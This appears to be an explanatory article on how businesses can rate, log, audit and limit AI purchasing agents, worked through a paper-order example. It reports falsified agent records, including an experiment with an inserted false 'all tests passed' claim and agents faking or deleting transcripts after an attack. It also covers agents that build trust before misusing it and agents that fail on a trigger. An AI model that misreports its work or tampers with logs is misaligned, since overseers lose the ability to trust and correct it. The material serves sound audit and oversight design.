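Copying makes ratings more useful, because a report on one copy of an agent applies to every copy with the same configuration. If 1,000 businesses run that configuration and each reports on 10 orders a week, there are 10,000 reports after one week. These reports are useful even if the prospect of a bad rating doesn't change the agent's behavior.

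Ratings from other users work well for a standard product that many businesses run unchanged, but badly for Ana's agent, because her company wrote its own instructions and the agent's memory changes with every order. If each change starts a new record, the agent will never have more than a few ratings. If small changes don't count, an owner can alter the agent a little at a time while keeping its old ratings. Hu and colleagues call this the granularity problem and do not solve it. Even an agent that never changes can behave well in ordinary cases and badly when it meets a particular trigger, so 10,000 good reports may not cover the order that goes wrong.

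Together, the two replies show that reputation can work for agents, at least to some extent. The supplier can check one record of the company's honesty and another of the software's accuracy, though people could still invent ratings in either.

### Proof of payment

Xiong and colleagues recommend that registries hide agents that have no working file, give each label a fixed scale, replace the average with a more robust statistic, ask reviewers for proof of a real interaction, make ratings more expensive when more money depends on them, and limit the combined influence of reviewers who share a funder.

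Making the average less sensitive to extreme ratings helps little without the other fixes. One extreme rating barely changes a median, but if an agent has 20 honest ratings, 21 fake ratings of 100 will raise its median to 100. Those 21 ratings would cost about 6 cents on Base, less than the cost of the 60 needed to bring the capped average to 90.

Requiring proof of payment would exclude nearly all of the ratings in the study, but it wouldn't show that the reviewer and the agent are independent. An attacker can pay its own agent $1,200 and then praise it, losing only the transaction fee. If a marketplace takes a 5% commission, each fake sale costs $60, and 100 of them cost $6,000. A marketplace with no commission gets much less protection from the same rule.

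Zhang and colleagues compared two simple rules for limiting how much buyers may pay a stranger. One raises the limit with the number of good ratings, and the other with the reported value of past deals. Under either rule, 10,000 fake identities multiplied the amount honest buyers could lose by 10,000. The test mainly confirms arithmetic, because both rules add up whatever the identities report.

### AgentValve

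Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve to limit what fake identities can gain, without having to detect them. It records how much each agent may risk on each of the others, rather than calculating a score. A buyer can pay a stranger only through a chain of agents linked by these limits.

1. The buyer's software looks for a chain of agents from the buyer to the seller. Every link must have enough unused trust to cover the payment, or the software can split the payment between several chains.
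2. The payment goes through, and AgentValve reserves that amount on every link.
3. If the buyer is satisfied, AgentValve frees the reserved trust and adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller for the amount paid.
4. If the buyer complains, the reserved trust is gone for good. If the buyer doesn't respond by a deadline, AgentValve frees it without adding a link.

Suppose honest agents have extended $20 of trust in total to an attacker's identities. The attacker can create 10,000 more identities and have them trust each other with $1,000 each, but every payment from an honest buyer must still use part of that $20, so honest buyers can't have more than $20 at risk with the attacker at any moment.

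AgentValve's first links come from a few accounts that everyone has to assume are honest. A new seller can get a link from one of them by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives, so a cheat has to pay $20 before it can take $20. This fee is a version of the dues in Friedman and Resnick's proof. Cheng and Friedman's proof doesn't rule out AgentValve, because AgentValve gives some accounts a special role.

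In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed at the fixed limit. A payment over a single direct link cost about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, which is negligible for a $1,200 order but not for agents that charge a few cents per job. At the same prices, a payment split across eight chains of eight links would cost between 67 cents and $3.36.

The protection also blocks many honest payments while the network is small. Zhang and colleagues built a network from real Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, and tried 100 payments. At most 50 went through, and 44 were impossible under any settings because the network didn't contain enough trust to carry them. In larger and denser simulated networks, 98% to 100% of payments went through if the software could use at least two chains of up to ten links.

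The limit applies at any one moment, so losses can exceed it over time. A patient attacker can earn more trust by behaving well, and if buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, AgentValve frees the trust for the attacker to use again. A malicious buyer can also destroy trust between honest agents by complaining about good sellers. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage by capping the length of a chain. With at most six links, each dollar the attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most $5 of trust.

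AgentValve protects a buyer who pays a stranger, while the supplier takes a risk by shipping to a stranger who hasn't paid. The same design could limit how much credit suppliers extend, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

### Reading a score

Suppose the purchasing agent has a score of 96 out of 100 from 140 ratings. The supplier should confirm that the rated account belongs to Ana's company and hasn't changed owners since it received those ratings. The supplier should also compare the score with other agents' scores, because ratings tend to be high and 96 may be ordinary. Nearly all Airbnb listings, for example, have between 4.5 and 5 stars.

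The supplier can then look at the ratings themselves. Say 100 of the 140 have no proof of payment, so it ignores them. Of the other 40, 25 come from accounts that got their first coins from the same address, so it ignores those too. The remaining 15 are all favourable, but 6 of them are from before the company replaced the agent's model.

All 15 ratings are evidence about the company, because the company stayed the same throughout. If none of those reviewers had trouble getting paid, the 95% upper bound on the rate of payment problems is 18%, by the same calculation as for Ana's invoices. Only 9 ratings are about the present configuration, and they give an upper bound of 28% on the error rate. Both figures assume that the reviewers are a fair sample of the agent's customers. They may not be, since people who are very pleased or very angry are more likely to leave a rating.

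The size of the earlier orders also matters. If all 15 were for less than $100, they are weak evidence of how the agent would handle a $1,200 order, because a cheat could have placed them to build a record. A few bad ratings deserve the same scrutiny as good ones, since a competitor can buy them just as cheaply.

An agent with 100 unproven ratings isn't much more trustworthy than one with none, because its owner could have bought those ratings on Base for about 27 cents.

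## Checking the record of what the agent did

For someone who has to answer for an agent's actions, a log that lists them one by one is more useful than a rating that sums them up for strangers. On 1 December, Ben wants to know what the purchasing agent did in November, while Ana was away.

A good log lets him check whether the agent stayed within its authority, even though Ana isn't there to say what she allowed. He can also use it to settle disputes. If the supplier says the agent ordered 40 boxes and the company expected 4, the log should show which number the agent sent. Whoever takes over the agent next can also use the log as evidence. Ana's count of 2 errors in 200 may have left out mistakes she fixed, but a log that keeps both the agent's drafts and the final entries would show them.

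### What an entry should contain

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes an agent log with eight fields per entry, from the action the model proposed to what changed as a result. The table adapts these fields to the $1,200 order.

| Question | Entry for this order |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | The purchasing agent's identifier, and that of any agent that asked it to act |
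| Under which credential? | A hash of the delegation credential that Ana signed |
| Which configuration? | The model version, and hashes of the program, tools and instructions |
| What did the agent read? | A hash of the stock list |
| What did it request? | 40 boxes of paper at $30 each, for delivery to the company's office |
| Which checks and approvals applied? | The order was within the $2,000 limit and needed no human approval |
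| What resulted? | The supplier accepted it as order 5512 |
| When? | 10 November, 10:02 |

Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action the model proposed separately from the action that ran, because the software between the model and the supplier can change the action before it runs. They leave out the model's written reasoning because it varies between vendors, it may be confidential, and the vendor may forbid customers to log it.

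The details of a request matter as much as its type. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a draft internet standard for agent identity lists seven minimum fields for audit records but doesn't require details such as the recipient. An entry that reads "placed an order" can't settle a dispute about 40 boxes. The order number is just as important because it lets Ben match the entry with the supplier's records.

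### Detecting a changed entry

A tamper-evident log lets anyone who checks it detect later changes to its entries. The usual method is a hash chain, where each entry's hash covers its contents and the previous entry's hash. In *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a gateway that allows or blocks agents' tool calls, the hash also covers a sequence number, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap.

In a toy hash chain, the software calculates each order's hash by multiplying the previous hash by 10, adding the order's amount, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 23. The first calculation uses 0 as the previous hash. Suppose the log has three orders and someone later changes the second from $900 to $300.

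| Entry | Original amount | Hash in the log | Amount after the change | Hash that Ben computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | 4 | $1,200 | 4 |
| 2 | $900 | 20 | $300 | 18 |
| 3 | $450 | 6 | $450 | 9 |

Ben recomputes the chain from the start. At entry 2 he gets 18 where the log has 20, so he knows that someone has changed the entry or its hash. If the forger also replaces the 20 with 18, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where Ben gets 9 and the log has 6. If the forger replaces the 6 as well, the whole log is consistent again. Ben can then detect the change only if he knows that the latest hash, now 9, used to be 6.

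The company should therefore regularly deposit the latest hash with someone who doesn't answer to whoever runs the agent, such as an outside auditor or a timestamping service. A forger can still rewrite any entries added since the last deposit, so hourly deposits protect more of the log than monthly ones. A deposited hash also stops the company from showing one version of the log to the supplier and another to its auditor.

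### Tree-shaped logs

With a plain chain, a supplier that wants to check one order has to go through the company's other entries too. A tree-shaped log, or Merkle tree, avoids this. The software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until only one hash is left. The company deposits this last hash, called the root, with an outside party.

Say the log has four orders, for $1,200, $900, $450 and $260. Their toy hashes, the remainders after dividing by 23, are 4, 3, 13 and 7. To combine two hashes, the software multiplies the left one by 10, adds the right one and again keeps the remainder. The first pair gives 20, the second gives 22, and combining those results gives a root of 15.

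The supplier that received the $450 order can now check that the log includes it:

1. It hashes its own copy of the order and gets 13.
2. The company sends it two numbers, 7 and 20.
3. The supplier combines 13 with 7 and gets 22, then combines 20 with 22 and gets 15.
4. This matches the lodged root, so the log contains the order.

The supplier has not seen any of the other orders. The proof also stays short as the log grows, and 20 hashes are enough for a log of a million entries.

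### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a log that combines these methods. It chains all events, builds a tree for each batch of 100, and records a hash for each batch on a public blockchain. Each batch hash also covers the one before, so nobody can remove a whole batch unnoticed.

In tests on up to 10,000 simulated events, the full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event. The paper counts all 48 as added time, but ordinary logging already took 20, so the system really added about 27. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. Roughly one event in 100 took 30 milliseconds or more because it closed a batch. On a small set of real events from a coding agent, the system added about 14 microseconds. These delays are negligible for an agent that places a few orders a day.

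Recording the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap blockchain, at the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assume. They think a public blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral outsider in advance. Two companies that trade regularly could agree on a timestamping service instead, which may be simpler and cheaper.

They also tried to tamper with the log at ten positions. The hash chain alone missed edits and deletions at the end, because no later entry depended on the last one. Adding the tree fixed this. When they created a second, conflicting version of the log, only the lodged hashes exposed it.

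### An unaltered log can still be incomplete

These methods protect only the entries in the log. If the agent places an order and its software never logs it, every hash is still correct. Integrity, which means that nobody has altered the entries, therefore doesn't guarantee completeness, which means that the log contains every relevant action. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

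An auditor checking the claim that every order in November was within the agent's authority can find that the records support it, contradict it, or can't settle it. In analyzing such audits, Zhao and colleagues assume that the audited party, meaning the agent and whoever runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never invents one. They also assume that outsiders such as the supplier accurately record what reaches them, and that the audited party can't change those records.

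Under these assumptions, Ben can use the agent's own log to disprove the claim. If the log contains an order for $2,500 and the limit was $2,000, the agent exceeded its authority, even if other entries are missing. Some violations consist of a missing step, such as an order that nobody approved. To prove that an approval is missing, Ben also needs a complete list of approvals written by someone outside the audited party, because the approval might exist somewhere he hasn't looked.

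But the log can't show that the claim is true:

1. Suppose the agent placed two orders in November, both allowed, and logged both. The claim is true.
2. Now suppose it placed the same two orders and a third for $5,000, but logged only the first two. The claim is false.
3. The two logs are identical, including every hash and signature. A hash lodged outside is also the same, because it covers only the entries that the log contains.
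4. Any rule that reads only the log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. "True" would be wrong in the second case and "false" would be wrong in the first, so the only verdict that is never wrong is that the log can't settle the claim.

The suppliers' records can tell the two cases apart, because the supplier that received the $5,000 order has its own copy.

The proof is simple and relies heavily on its assumptions. Agents' software can invent entries as well as omit them. Invented entries are less of a concern when a log shows a violation, because a company has little reason to invent evidence against itself, although an employee with a grudge might. The proof also rules out only certainty, so Ben could still have good reason to believe a log is complete if attestation showed that every order had to pass through an unmodified program that logs it. Bindschaedler and colleagues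 suggest this as future work, and note that someone might still bypass the program.

### What the auditor can conclude from different records

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the three verdicts with an invented case. A firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. So that an auditor can check this, Zhao and colleagues narrow it to the claim that every email with an attachment sent outside the firm in March had prior permission naming the recipient and the file. One server stores the permissions, and a separate mail gateway logs every delivery.

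| What the auditor has | What follows |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Nothing about March, since settings don't show what the agent sent |
| An email on which the agent's log, the permission server and the gateway all agree | This email complied |
| An email that a user confirmed in the agent's chat window, with no permission in the server's complete log | This email broke the policy, so the claim is false |
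| An email from an hour for which the server's log is lost | Nobody can tell whether this email complied |
| Four emails in the gateway's log, but three in the agent's signed log | Nobody can tell yet who sent the fourth, since people share the agent's account |

The email confirmed in the chat window breaks the policy because the policy requires permission from the separate server, and the agent's own software recorded the confirmation. The user may well have wanted to send the email. The auditor should report the lost log as a fault, but the loss doesn't prove that permission was missing. Zhao and colleagues haven't tested the method on a real agent, so we don't know how long such an audit takes or how often auditors would disagree.

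### Twenty-eight false records

An experiment cited by Zhao and colleagues shows how little a hash chain does against false entries. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-source coding agent aider by adding a hash chain to the record kept by its harness, the software that runs the agent. The researchers then made the harness omit a reply from the model in 14 runs and add a sentence claiming that all the tests had passed in 14 others. The hash chain verified every time, so it flagged none of the 28 faults. A separate log that they kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

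Dai and colleagues call the outside log a ledger. It records everything that passes between the harness and the model, every program the agent starts and every file it changes. They compare it with the harness's record to find events missing from the record and entries that were invented or altered.

The chain was bound to score zero because the harness hashed the false record after writing it. The ledger got its perfect score on the easiest test, since the researchers knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, which used new GPT-5.5 runs and comparison rules fixed beforehand, the ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. In another test, which covered five record formats, it exposed 109 of 115 alterations but also raised false alarms on 37 of the 115 unaltered records until Dai and colleagues added exceptions to the rules.

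Omissions also happen by accident. When a model sent the SWE-agent harness several tool calls in one reply, the harness refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. These gaps appeared in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues also examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

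Human readers in the study were bad at noticing false entries, so Ben may not catch them by reading carefully. By majority vote among three readers, they flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% and 42%. The two models tested on records where the harness had left out a reply couldn't tell them from accurate ones.

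A ledger can also contain false information. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failing test result to a pass before the model saw it. The ledger's copy of the messages contained the same false result, but its separate record of how each program ended revealed the failure in all 11 runs where one had occurred. Ben should therefore compare a purchasing agent's log with deliveries and payments as well as with messages.

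All of these runs were coding tasks that took at most seven minutes. The ledger is also only as trustworthy as whoever runs it. If Ana's company ran it, the supplier would still be relying on the company's word. Dai and colleagues partly addressed this by obtaining the model vendor's copies of 708 model calls, all of which matched the ledger exactly.

Agents may also tamper with the record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports that the investigators of July's attack on Hugging Face documented attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts. Brömme concludes that evidence about agents shouldn't depend only on records the agents can influence. He adds that storing a hash of the record externally doesn't solve this by itself, because compromised software can record a harmless substitute and store the hash of that instead.

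### Receipts signed by the service

The supplier is well placed to keep an independent record, because it receives the order directly. A receipt is a signed record of one action, and it can come from the agent's side or from the service that received the action. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, designed a protocol called Sello, in which the receiving service signs. For the $1,200 order it would work like this:

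1. The agent presents a signed token that contains the company's public encryption key. Anyone can use this key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Because the key is inside the signed token, the agent can't substitute another.
2. The supplier checks the token and accepts or refuses the order.
3. The supplier writes a receipt with the agent's identifier, the type of action, hashes of the request and the reply, the result and the time.
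4. The supplier encrypts the receipt with the company's public key and signs it with its own private key.
5. The supplier adds the receipt to a public tamper-evident log, which returns a proof that the receipt is in it.

Ben can find the receipts later by searching the log for a hash of the token. He checks each signature and proof, then decrypts the contents. The receipts contain only a hash of the order, so he also needs a copy of the order to compare with it.

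Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to reach a real public log. Neither an agent nor a thief who controls the computer it runs on can forge a receipt without the supplier's private key.

The receipt protects Ana's company against a false log from its own agent. It is weaker evidence in a dispute with the supplier, because the supplier wrote it. The supplier needs the order the agent signed. Each side should therefore keep something the other signed. If the signed order and the receipt both cover 40 boxes, the company can't credibly say it ordered 4.

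A supplier that doesn't take part issues no receipts, so Ben can't conclude from an empty log that the agent did nothing. Figuera acknowledges that as of 2026 no services have adopted the protocol and that they have no particular reason to. Laws, payment systems or customers could give them a reason, but for now Ben has to use the invoices and account statements that suppliers already send.

A dishonest supplier can also work with whoever runs the agent to sign a false receipt. Figuera suggests comparing records from several services. A real delivery of paper would normally leave a record with a courier, and a real payment would leave one with a bank. The check fails if everyone involved is part of the fraud.

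Even if all the suppliers are honest, Ben may not get every receipt. The operator of the public log could return 10 receipts when there are 20, and all 10 would pass every check. Ben could download the whole log and search it himself, or suppliers could send their receipts to several independent logs. Figuera also suggests that chosen services send the company regular signals whether or not the agent calls them, so that a missing signal would be suspicious, but he hasn't built this.

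### Privacy, retention and access

A log detailed enough for an audit also contains a lot of private information, such as the prices the company pays or a message in which Ana explains why she is on leave. Brömme recommends keeping the contents in the company's own storage and putting only hashes in the outside record. But a hash alone can still reveal private information. For example, if it covers only the amount of an order, anyone can find that amount by hashing every amount up to $2,000 until one matches. The software should add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

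Nobody needs access to the whole record. The supplier can verify its own order with a tree proof. In Agent Flight Recorder, each event has its own encryption key, so an auditor investigating 3 of 1,000 events gets only 3 keys. This protection ends if a court orders the company to hand over the key from which the software derives the others. The agent and whoever runs it should be able to add entries but not change or delete them.

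Sello's public log hides what each receipt contains, but not which service signed it. Anyone who gets a copy of the agent's token can find all the receipts linked to it and list the company's suppliers. If the company loses its private key, nobody can read the old receipts. Ana therefore shouldn't be the only person who has the key. If she were, Ben also couldn't read the receipts while she was away.

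Deleting old entries to meet a retention limit breaks the chain that reveals tampering. Kodathala's system erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the entries and their hashes, so the chain can still be verified and the log still shows that a decision was made and what it was. In Agent Flight Recorder, the company would have to destroy the key for the whole batch, because the software could otherwise recreate the key for any event in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether this counts as erasure under EU privacy law depends on the circumstances.

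The company should keep the contents at least until suppliers can no longer dispute an order. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Figuera reports that it also requires organisations using these systems to keep the logs for six months. Zhao and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. These rules wouldn't normally cover an agent that buys paper, so the company has to choose how long to keep its records. Brömme suggests lodging a separate hash for each event such as an approval, an external tool call or a change of permission, and handling routine messages in batches.

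### How Ben audits November

1. Ben writes down the claim before he opens the log. It is that every order the agent placed from 1 to 30 November was for office supplies, cost no more than $2,000 including tax, and had a valid credential at the time. He also decides whether office chairs count as supplies, so that he can't adjust the rule to fit the orders he finds.
2. He lists the records he needs and who writes each one. The agent's log comes from the agent's software, the credentials and withdrawals from the company's identity provider, and the account statements from suppliers and the bank. He asks the suppliers and the bank for their records directly, because the agent may be able to alter anything in the mailbox it uses.
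3. He verifies the log's hash chain and compares the latest hash with the one lodged outside on 30 November. If they differ, he treats the log as unreliable but carries on with the other records.
4. He matches the records in both directions. Say the log has 14 orders and the suppliers' statements have 15. All 14 match, and the unmatched order is for $600. It came from the company's account, which a colleague could also have used, so Ben asks the supplier for the signed order. If the signature fits the agent's key, the agent placed an order that its log omits.
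5. He checks each order against the credential that was valid on that day, since the limits may have changed during the month. A single order for $2,160 makes the claim false, even if he never finds out who placed the $600 order.
6. He looks for suppliers he didn't know to ask. An order from an unfamiliar shop won't be on any statement he requested, and if it was on credit, the payment may not leave the bank until December or January. He therefore compares the log with deliveries and unexpected invoices, and repeats the bank check after the payment terms have run out.
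7. He writes his conclusion no more broadly than the records allow. If all 15 orders comply, he can report that he found no violation among orders to the suppliers he contacted or in payments up to the date of his last check. He reports the missing log entry separately, because the software may drop a more expensive order next time.
8. He counts the agent's mistakes. An order for 400 boxes instead of 40 may be within the agent's authority if the boxes are cheap enough. He notes each error, who corrected it and which configuration was running, and keeps the orders he couldn't check on a separate list.

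Ben can hash his finished report and store that hash outside too, as Brömme suggests for monitoring reports. When Ana returns, she can use the hash to check whether anyone has changed the report since he wrote it.

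## Deciding how much to entrust and who pays for mistakes

Weeks before Ben's audit, the supplier has to decide whether to ship the $1,200 order. Even after every check, the order might still be bad. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on what the supplier could gain and lose.

Leaving tax aside, suppose the goods cost the supplier $1,170, so a good order earns it $30. If nobody pays, it loses the goods and spends another $30 on reminders, or $1,200 in all. Let B be the gain from a good order, L the loss from a bad one that the supplier can't recover, and p the chance of a bad one. On average, the supplier gains by accepting when:

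(1 − p) × B > p × L

With B at $30, the highest acceptable loss is $270 if p is 10% and $1,470 if p is 2%. The supplier should accept this order at 2%, where it gains $5.40 on average, and refuse at 10%, where it loses $93. The break-even point is low, at about 2.4%, because one unpaid order wipes out the profit on 40 good ones.

Some bad orders cost the supplier much less than $1,200. Suppose there is a 1% chance that nobody pays and a 4% chance that the agent ordered the wrong quantity, in which case the company returns the goods and the supplier loses $60 on transport. The supplier then gains $14.10 on average. If it treated the whole 5% as unpaid orders, it would expect to lose $31.50 and turn away a profitable customer.

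### Deposits, delays and returns

The supplier can also change the terms of the order. A deposit reduces L, and the rule shows how large it has to be.

| Chance of a bad order | Highest acceptable loss | Smallest deposit for this order |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,470 | None |
| 5% | $570 | $630 |
| 10% | $270 | $930 |
| 20% | $120 | $1,080 |

The deposit only counts if the sender can't take it back. If a thief pays it with a stolen card, the bank will probably reverse the payment.

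A delay reduces p. At a 4% chance of a bad order, shipping at once loses the supplier $19.20 on average. Suppose it instead waits two days, at a cost of $5, and sends a notice to the address on the company's website rather than the one in the order. If someone at the company cancels three-quarters of the bad orders in that time, the supplier gains about $12 on average. The delay doesn't help if the notices go to Ana and nobody reads her mail.

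A right to take back unpaid goods also reduces L. If the supplier could always recover paper worth $1,000, it would lose only $200 on a bad order and could accept the order even at 10%. But a fraudster is unlikely to keep the paper where the supplier can find it. If recovery works half the time, the average loss is $700, which is too much at 10%.

A buyer's right of return works the other way. If Ana's company can return whatever its agent orders by mistake, it can safely give the agent more freedom, but the supplier pays for some of the mistakes.

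### When the chance of a bad order is a guess

The supplier doesn't know p. It has estimates of the agent's reliability, which depend on whose record or test it uses, and a rough idea of how often strangers are frauds. For a single order, it can use the average of its guesses. If it thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, it should decide as if p were 5%.

That shortcut fails when many losses happen at once. If 50 customers run the same agent and an update makes it misread quantities, the supplier may get 50 bad orders in one week. The supplier therefore needs to limit its total risk from any one agent configuration, as well as its risk on each order.

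Uncertainty also makes small trial orders worthwhile. Suppose 90% of new customers always pay and 10% never do. Shipping $1,200 of goods to a new customer earns $30 or loses $1,200, an average loss of $93. A $120 order at the same profit margin earns $3 or loses $120, an average loss of $9.30. But a customer who pays for the small order must be one of the 90%, so the supplier can then ship a full-sized order and earn $30. Over the two orders, the supplier gains $17.70 on average.

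### Graduated authority

The same reasoning supports graduated authority, in which an agent starts with low limits and close review and gets wider permission as evidence builds. Ben can calculate the limits from the acceptance rule. Suppose each payment he doesn't have to review saves him $5 worth of time, and a wrong payment can't be recovered. To be cautious, he uses the 95% upper bound on the error rate in place of p.

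| Invoices without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Largest payment without review |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Unknown | $0 |
| 59 | 5% | $95 |
| 299 | 1% | $495 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | $4,995 |

At Ana's pace of 200 invoices a year, the agent would need about 18 months to reach the $495 limit and 15 years to reach the last one. Ben can speed this up by rerunning old invoices. He can also reduce the loss from mistakes. If the company could usually recover 80% of a wrong payment, each limit would be five times as high. The table assumes that large invoices are no harder than small ones, which he should check before raising a limit.

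Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, give reasons to set limits by task as well as by agent. The three Google DeepMind researchers define delegation as more than handing out work, because it also transfers authority and responsibility. They argue that the right level of oversight depends on the task and should change with it. Two features of a task bear most directly on Ben's limits:

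- Reversibility. Drafting an email is easy to undo, while sending it, deleting a database or making a trade isn't. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on acts of the second kind.
- Verifiability. If Ben can cheaply check a result, he needs less trust in whoever produced it. He can check a total in seconds, but not whether the agent chose the best supplier.

By this standard, the agent could draft payments of any size from the first day but send only small ones. Tomašev and colleagues add that close monitoring of high-stakes work can cost so much that giving the work to a human is cheaper.

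They also want steeper "authority gradients" for irreversible tasks, meaning a larger gap in authority between the delegator and whoever does the work. But they warn that a steep gradient can stop the junior party from voicing doubts, a problem first studied among aircraft crews. Language models already tend to comply instead of objecting. If Ben tightens his control over large payments, he should also give the agent an easy way to flag an instruction that looks wrong.

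When the configuration changes, the limits should fall again. A full reset after every security fix would keep the agent at the lowest limits permanently, so Ben could restore a limit once the agent has passed a rerun of old invoices. The supplier should keep a credit limit for the company, which can stay the same when the model changes, and a separate limit on unusual quantities, which can't.

### Agents that build up trust in order to misuse it

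A cheat can pass the $120 trial order by paying for it. Its gain then depends on how fast the supplier raises the limit. Suppose it can resell goods for 80% of their price, so it loses 20% on every order it pays for.

If the limit starts at $75 and doubles after each paid order, the cheat pays for four orders totalling $1,125 and loses $225 on them. It then takes $1,200 of goods without paying, resells them for $960 and keeps $735. If the limit instead rises by $75 each time, the cheat has to pay for 15 orders totalling $9,000 before it can place one for $1,200. It would lose $1,800 on those 15 orders, so its best plan is to stop paying at the fourth or fifth order, for a gain of $150. If a new identity cost more than $150, even that plan would lose money.

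Slow growth may lead honest companies to buy elsewhere, since they would also need 15 orders to reach $1,200. The supplier can let companies get there faster if they pay a deposit or prove who they are.

An agent can misuse the trust it has earned even if its owner never planned it. It may handle easy orders well and fail on the first hard one, or fall victim to prompt injection. Ben should set a separate limit for each kind of task, so that processing 500 routine invoices doesn't earn the agent the right to change a supplier's bank details. He should also keep checking a random sample of payments below the limit, since an agent's behaviour might change once review stops.

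### When a principal is bound

Limits reduce a loss, and the law determines who bears it. Under the common law of agency, an agent has actual authority to do what its principal has told it to do and whatever is reasonably necessary to do it. It has apparent authority when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the principal has authorised the agent's act.

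Suppose the company privately told its agent to spend no more than $500 but gave the supplier a credential with a limit of $2,000. The agent has no actual authority to place the $1,200 order, but it has apparent authority, so the supplier could probably hold the company to the order. If the agent alone had claimed a limit of $2,000, the supplier would have a much weaker case, because an agent can't give itself authority by claiming to have it.

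The rules are harder to apply when a principal dies. Suppose Ana ran the business in her own name rather than through a company, and died on 5 November, five days before the order. Under the traditional rule, her agent's power ended at that moment, even if nobody knew. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, actual authority instead lasts until the agent has notice of the death, and apparent authority can last for as long as the supplier reasonably believes the agent still has it.

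An agent's power also traditionally ended when the principal lost mental capacity, which is when people most need someone to act for them. A durable power of attorney is a document that authorises someone to act for the principal and stays valid after that loss. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which many US states have adopted, a power of attorney is durable unless the document provides otherwise. It still ends when the principal dies, though the Act protects people who act in good faith without knowing of the death.

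These rules don't fit software well. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. A rule that depends on notice assumes someone who can learn of a death and stop acting. If an email about Ana's death sits unread in the mailbox her software monitors, it is unclear whether anyone has had notice. A human agent who claims authority they lack may have to compensate the supplier, but software has no money to do so. Ana can't grant a power of attorney to a program, but she could grant one to Ben, who could then use the program and be responsible for what it does.

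Treating software as a tool at least lets a contract bind an absent principal. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in nearly every US state, allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed it, so the order can bind Ana's company while she is on leave.

It is harder to settle who pays for a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that software had made on a cryptocurrency exchange at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer of the software that profited knew when he wrote it, and found that he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake. It held that the exchange had broken its contract by reversing the trades. On that reasoning, a supplier that ships 400 boxes in good faith might be able to hold the company to the order, although other courts may disagree.

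### Can software owe a duty of loyalty?

A human agent owes the principal fiduciary duties to put the principal's interests first, avoid conflicts of interest and hand over any secret profit. A principal who leaves an agent unsupervised depends heavily on these duties.

There is a strong case that software can't meet the duties of a human agent, such as loyalty. It isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it or make it repay a commission. A loyal agent must also go beyond its instructions by noticing and raising conflicts that nobody foresaw. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents have no hidden agenda of their own, but the agents' behaviour can still depart from what users want. The vendor's interests are a more ordinary danger. If the vendor earns a commission from one paper company, the agent may recommend that company's paper without any disloyal motive.

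The law can impose fiduciary duties on whoever provides or runs an AI agent, and there is a precedent in finance. In 2017, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed that companies offering automated investment advice owe the same fiduciary duties as other registered advisers. A court can then ask whether the company disclosed its commissions and took reasonable care, without having to decide whether the program was loyal. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal took a similar approach to a different duty. It ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

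I find no gap in principle, but the reply works only if the provider owes a fiduciary duty. A company that sells general-purpose software usually doesn't, and its contract may rule one out. The duty also wouldn't protect the supplier, because a fiduciary owes loyalty to the principal and not to the people it trades with.

### How businesses have responded

Businesses can set their own terms without waiting for courts to settle these questions. United Airlines adopted strict ones on 11 November 2026. An agent now needs United's written permission before it uses the airline's website or app, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*. The ban covers assistants that a traveller supervises and bookings through travel agencies, and United says it will cancel improper bookings without notice. Travellers also risk losing their frequent-flyer miles,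 according to news.at's *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung*, though United hasn't explained how it will recognise an agent that books through someone else.

United's stated reasons for the ban are that shared passwords expose personal data, that agents may buy or change things by mistake, and that passengers must personally confirm at check-in that their bags contain nothing dangerous. It may have commercial reasons too. Its chief executive said he didn't want "another middleman", and an analyst told CBS News (*United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*) that flight searches by bots cost airlines money.

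Other airlines chose differently, which matters most to a traveller whom nobody can reach:

| Airline | What an outside agent may do | If the traveller is unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| United | Research flights away from United's site and app, but not book without permission | The agent can't book |
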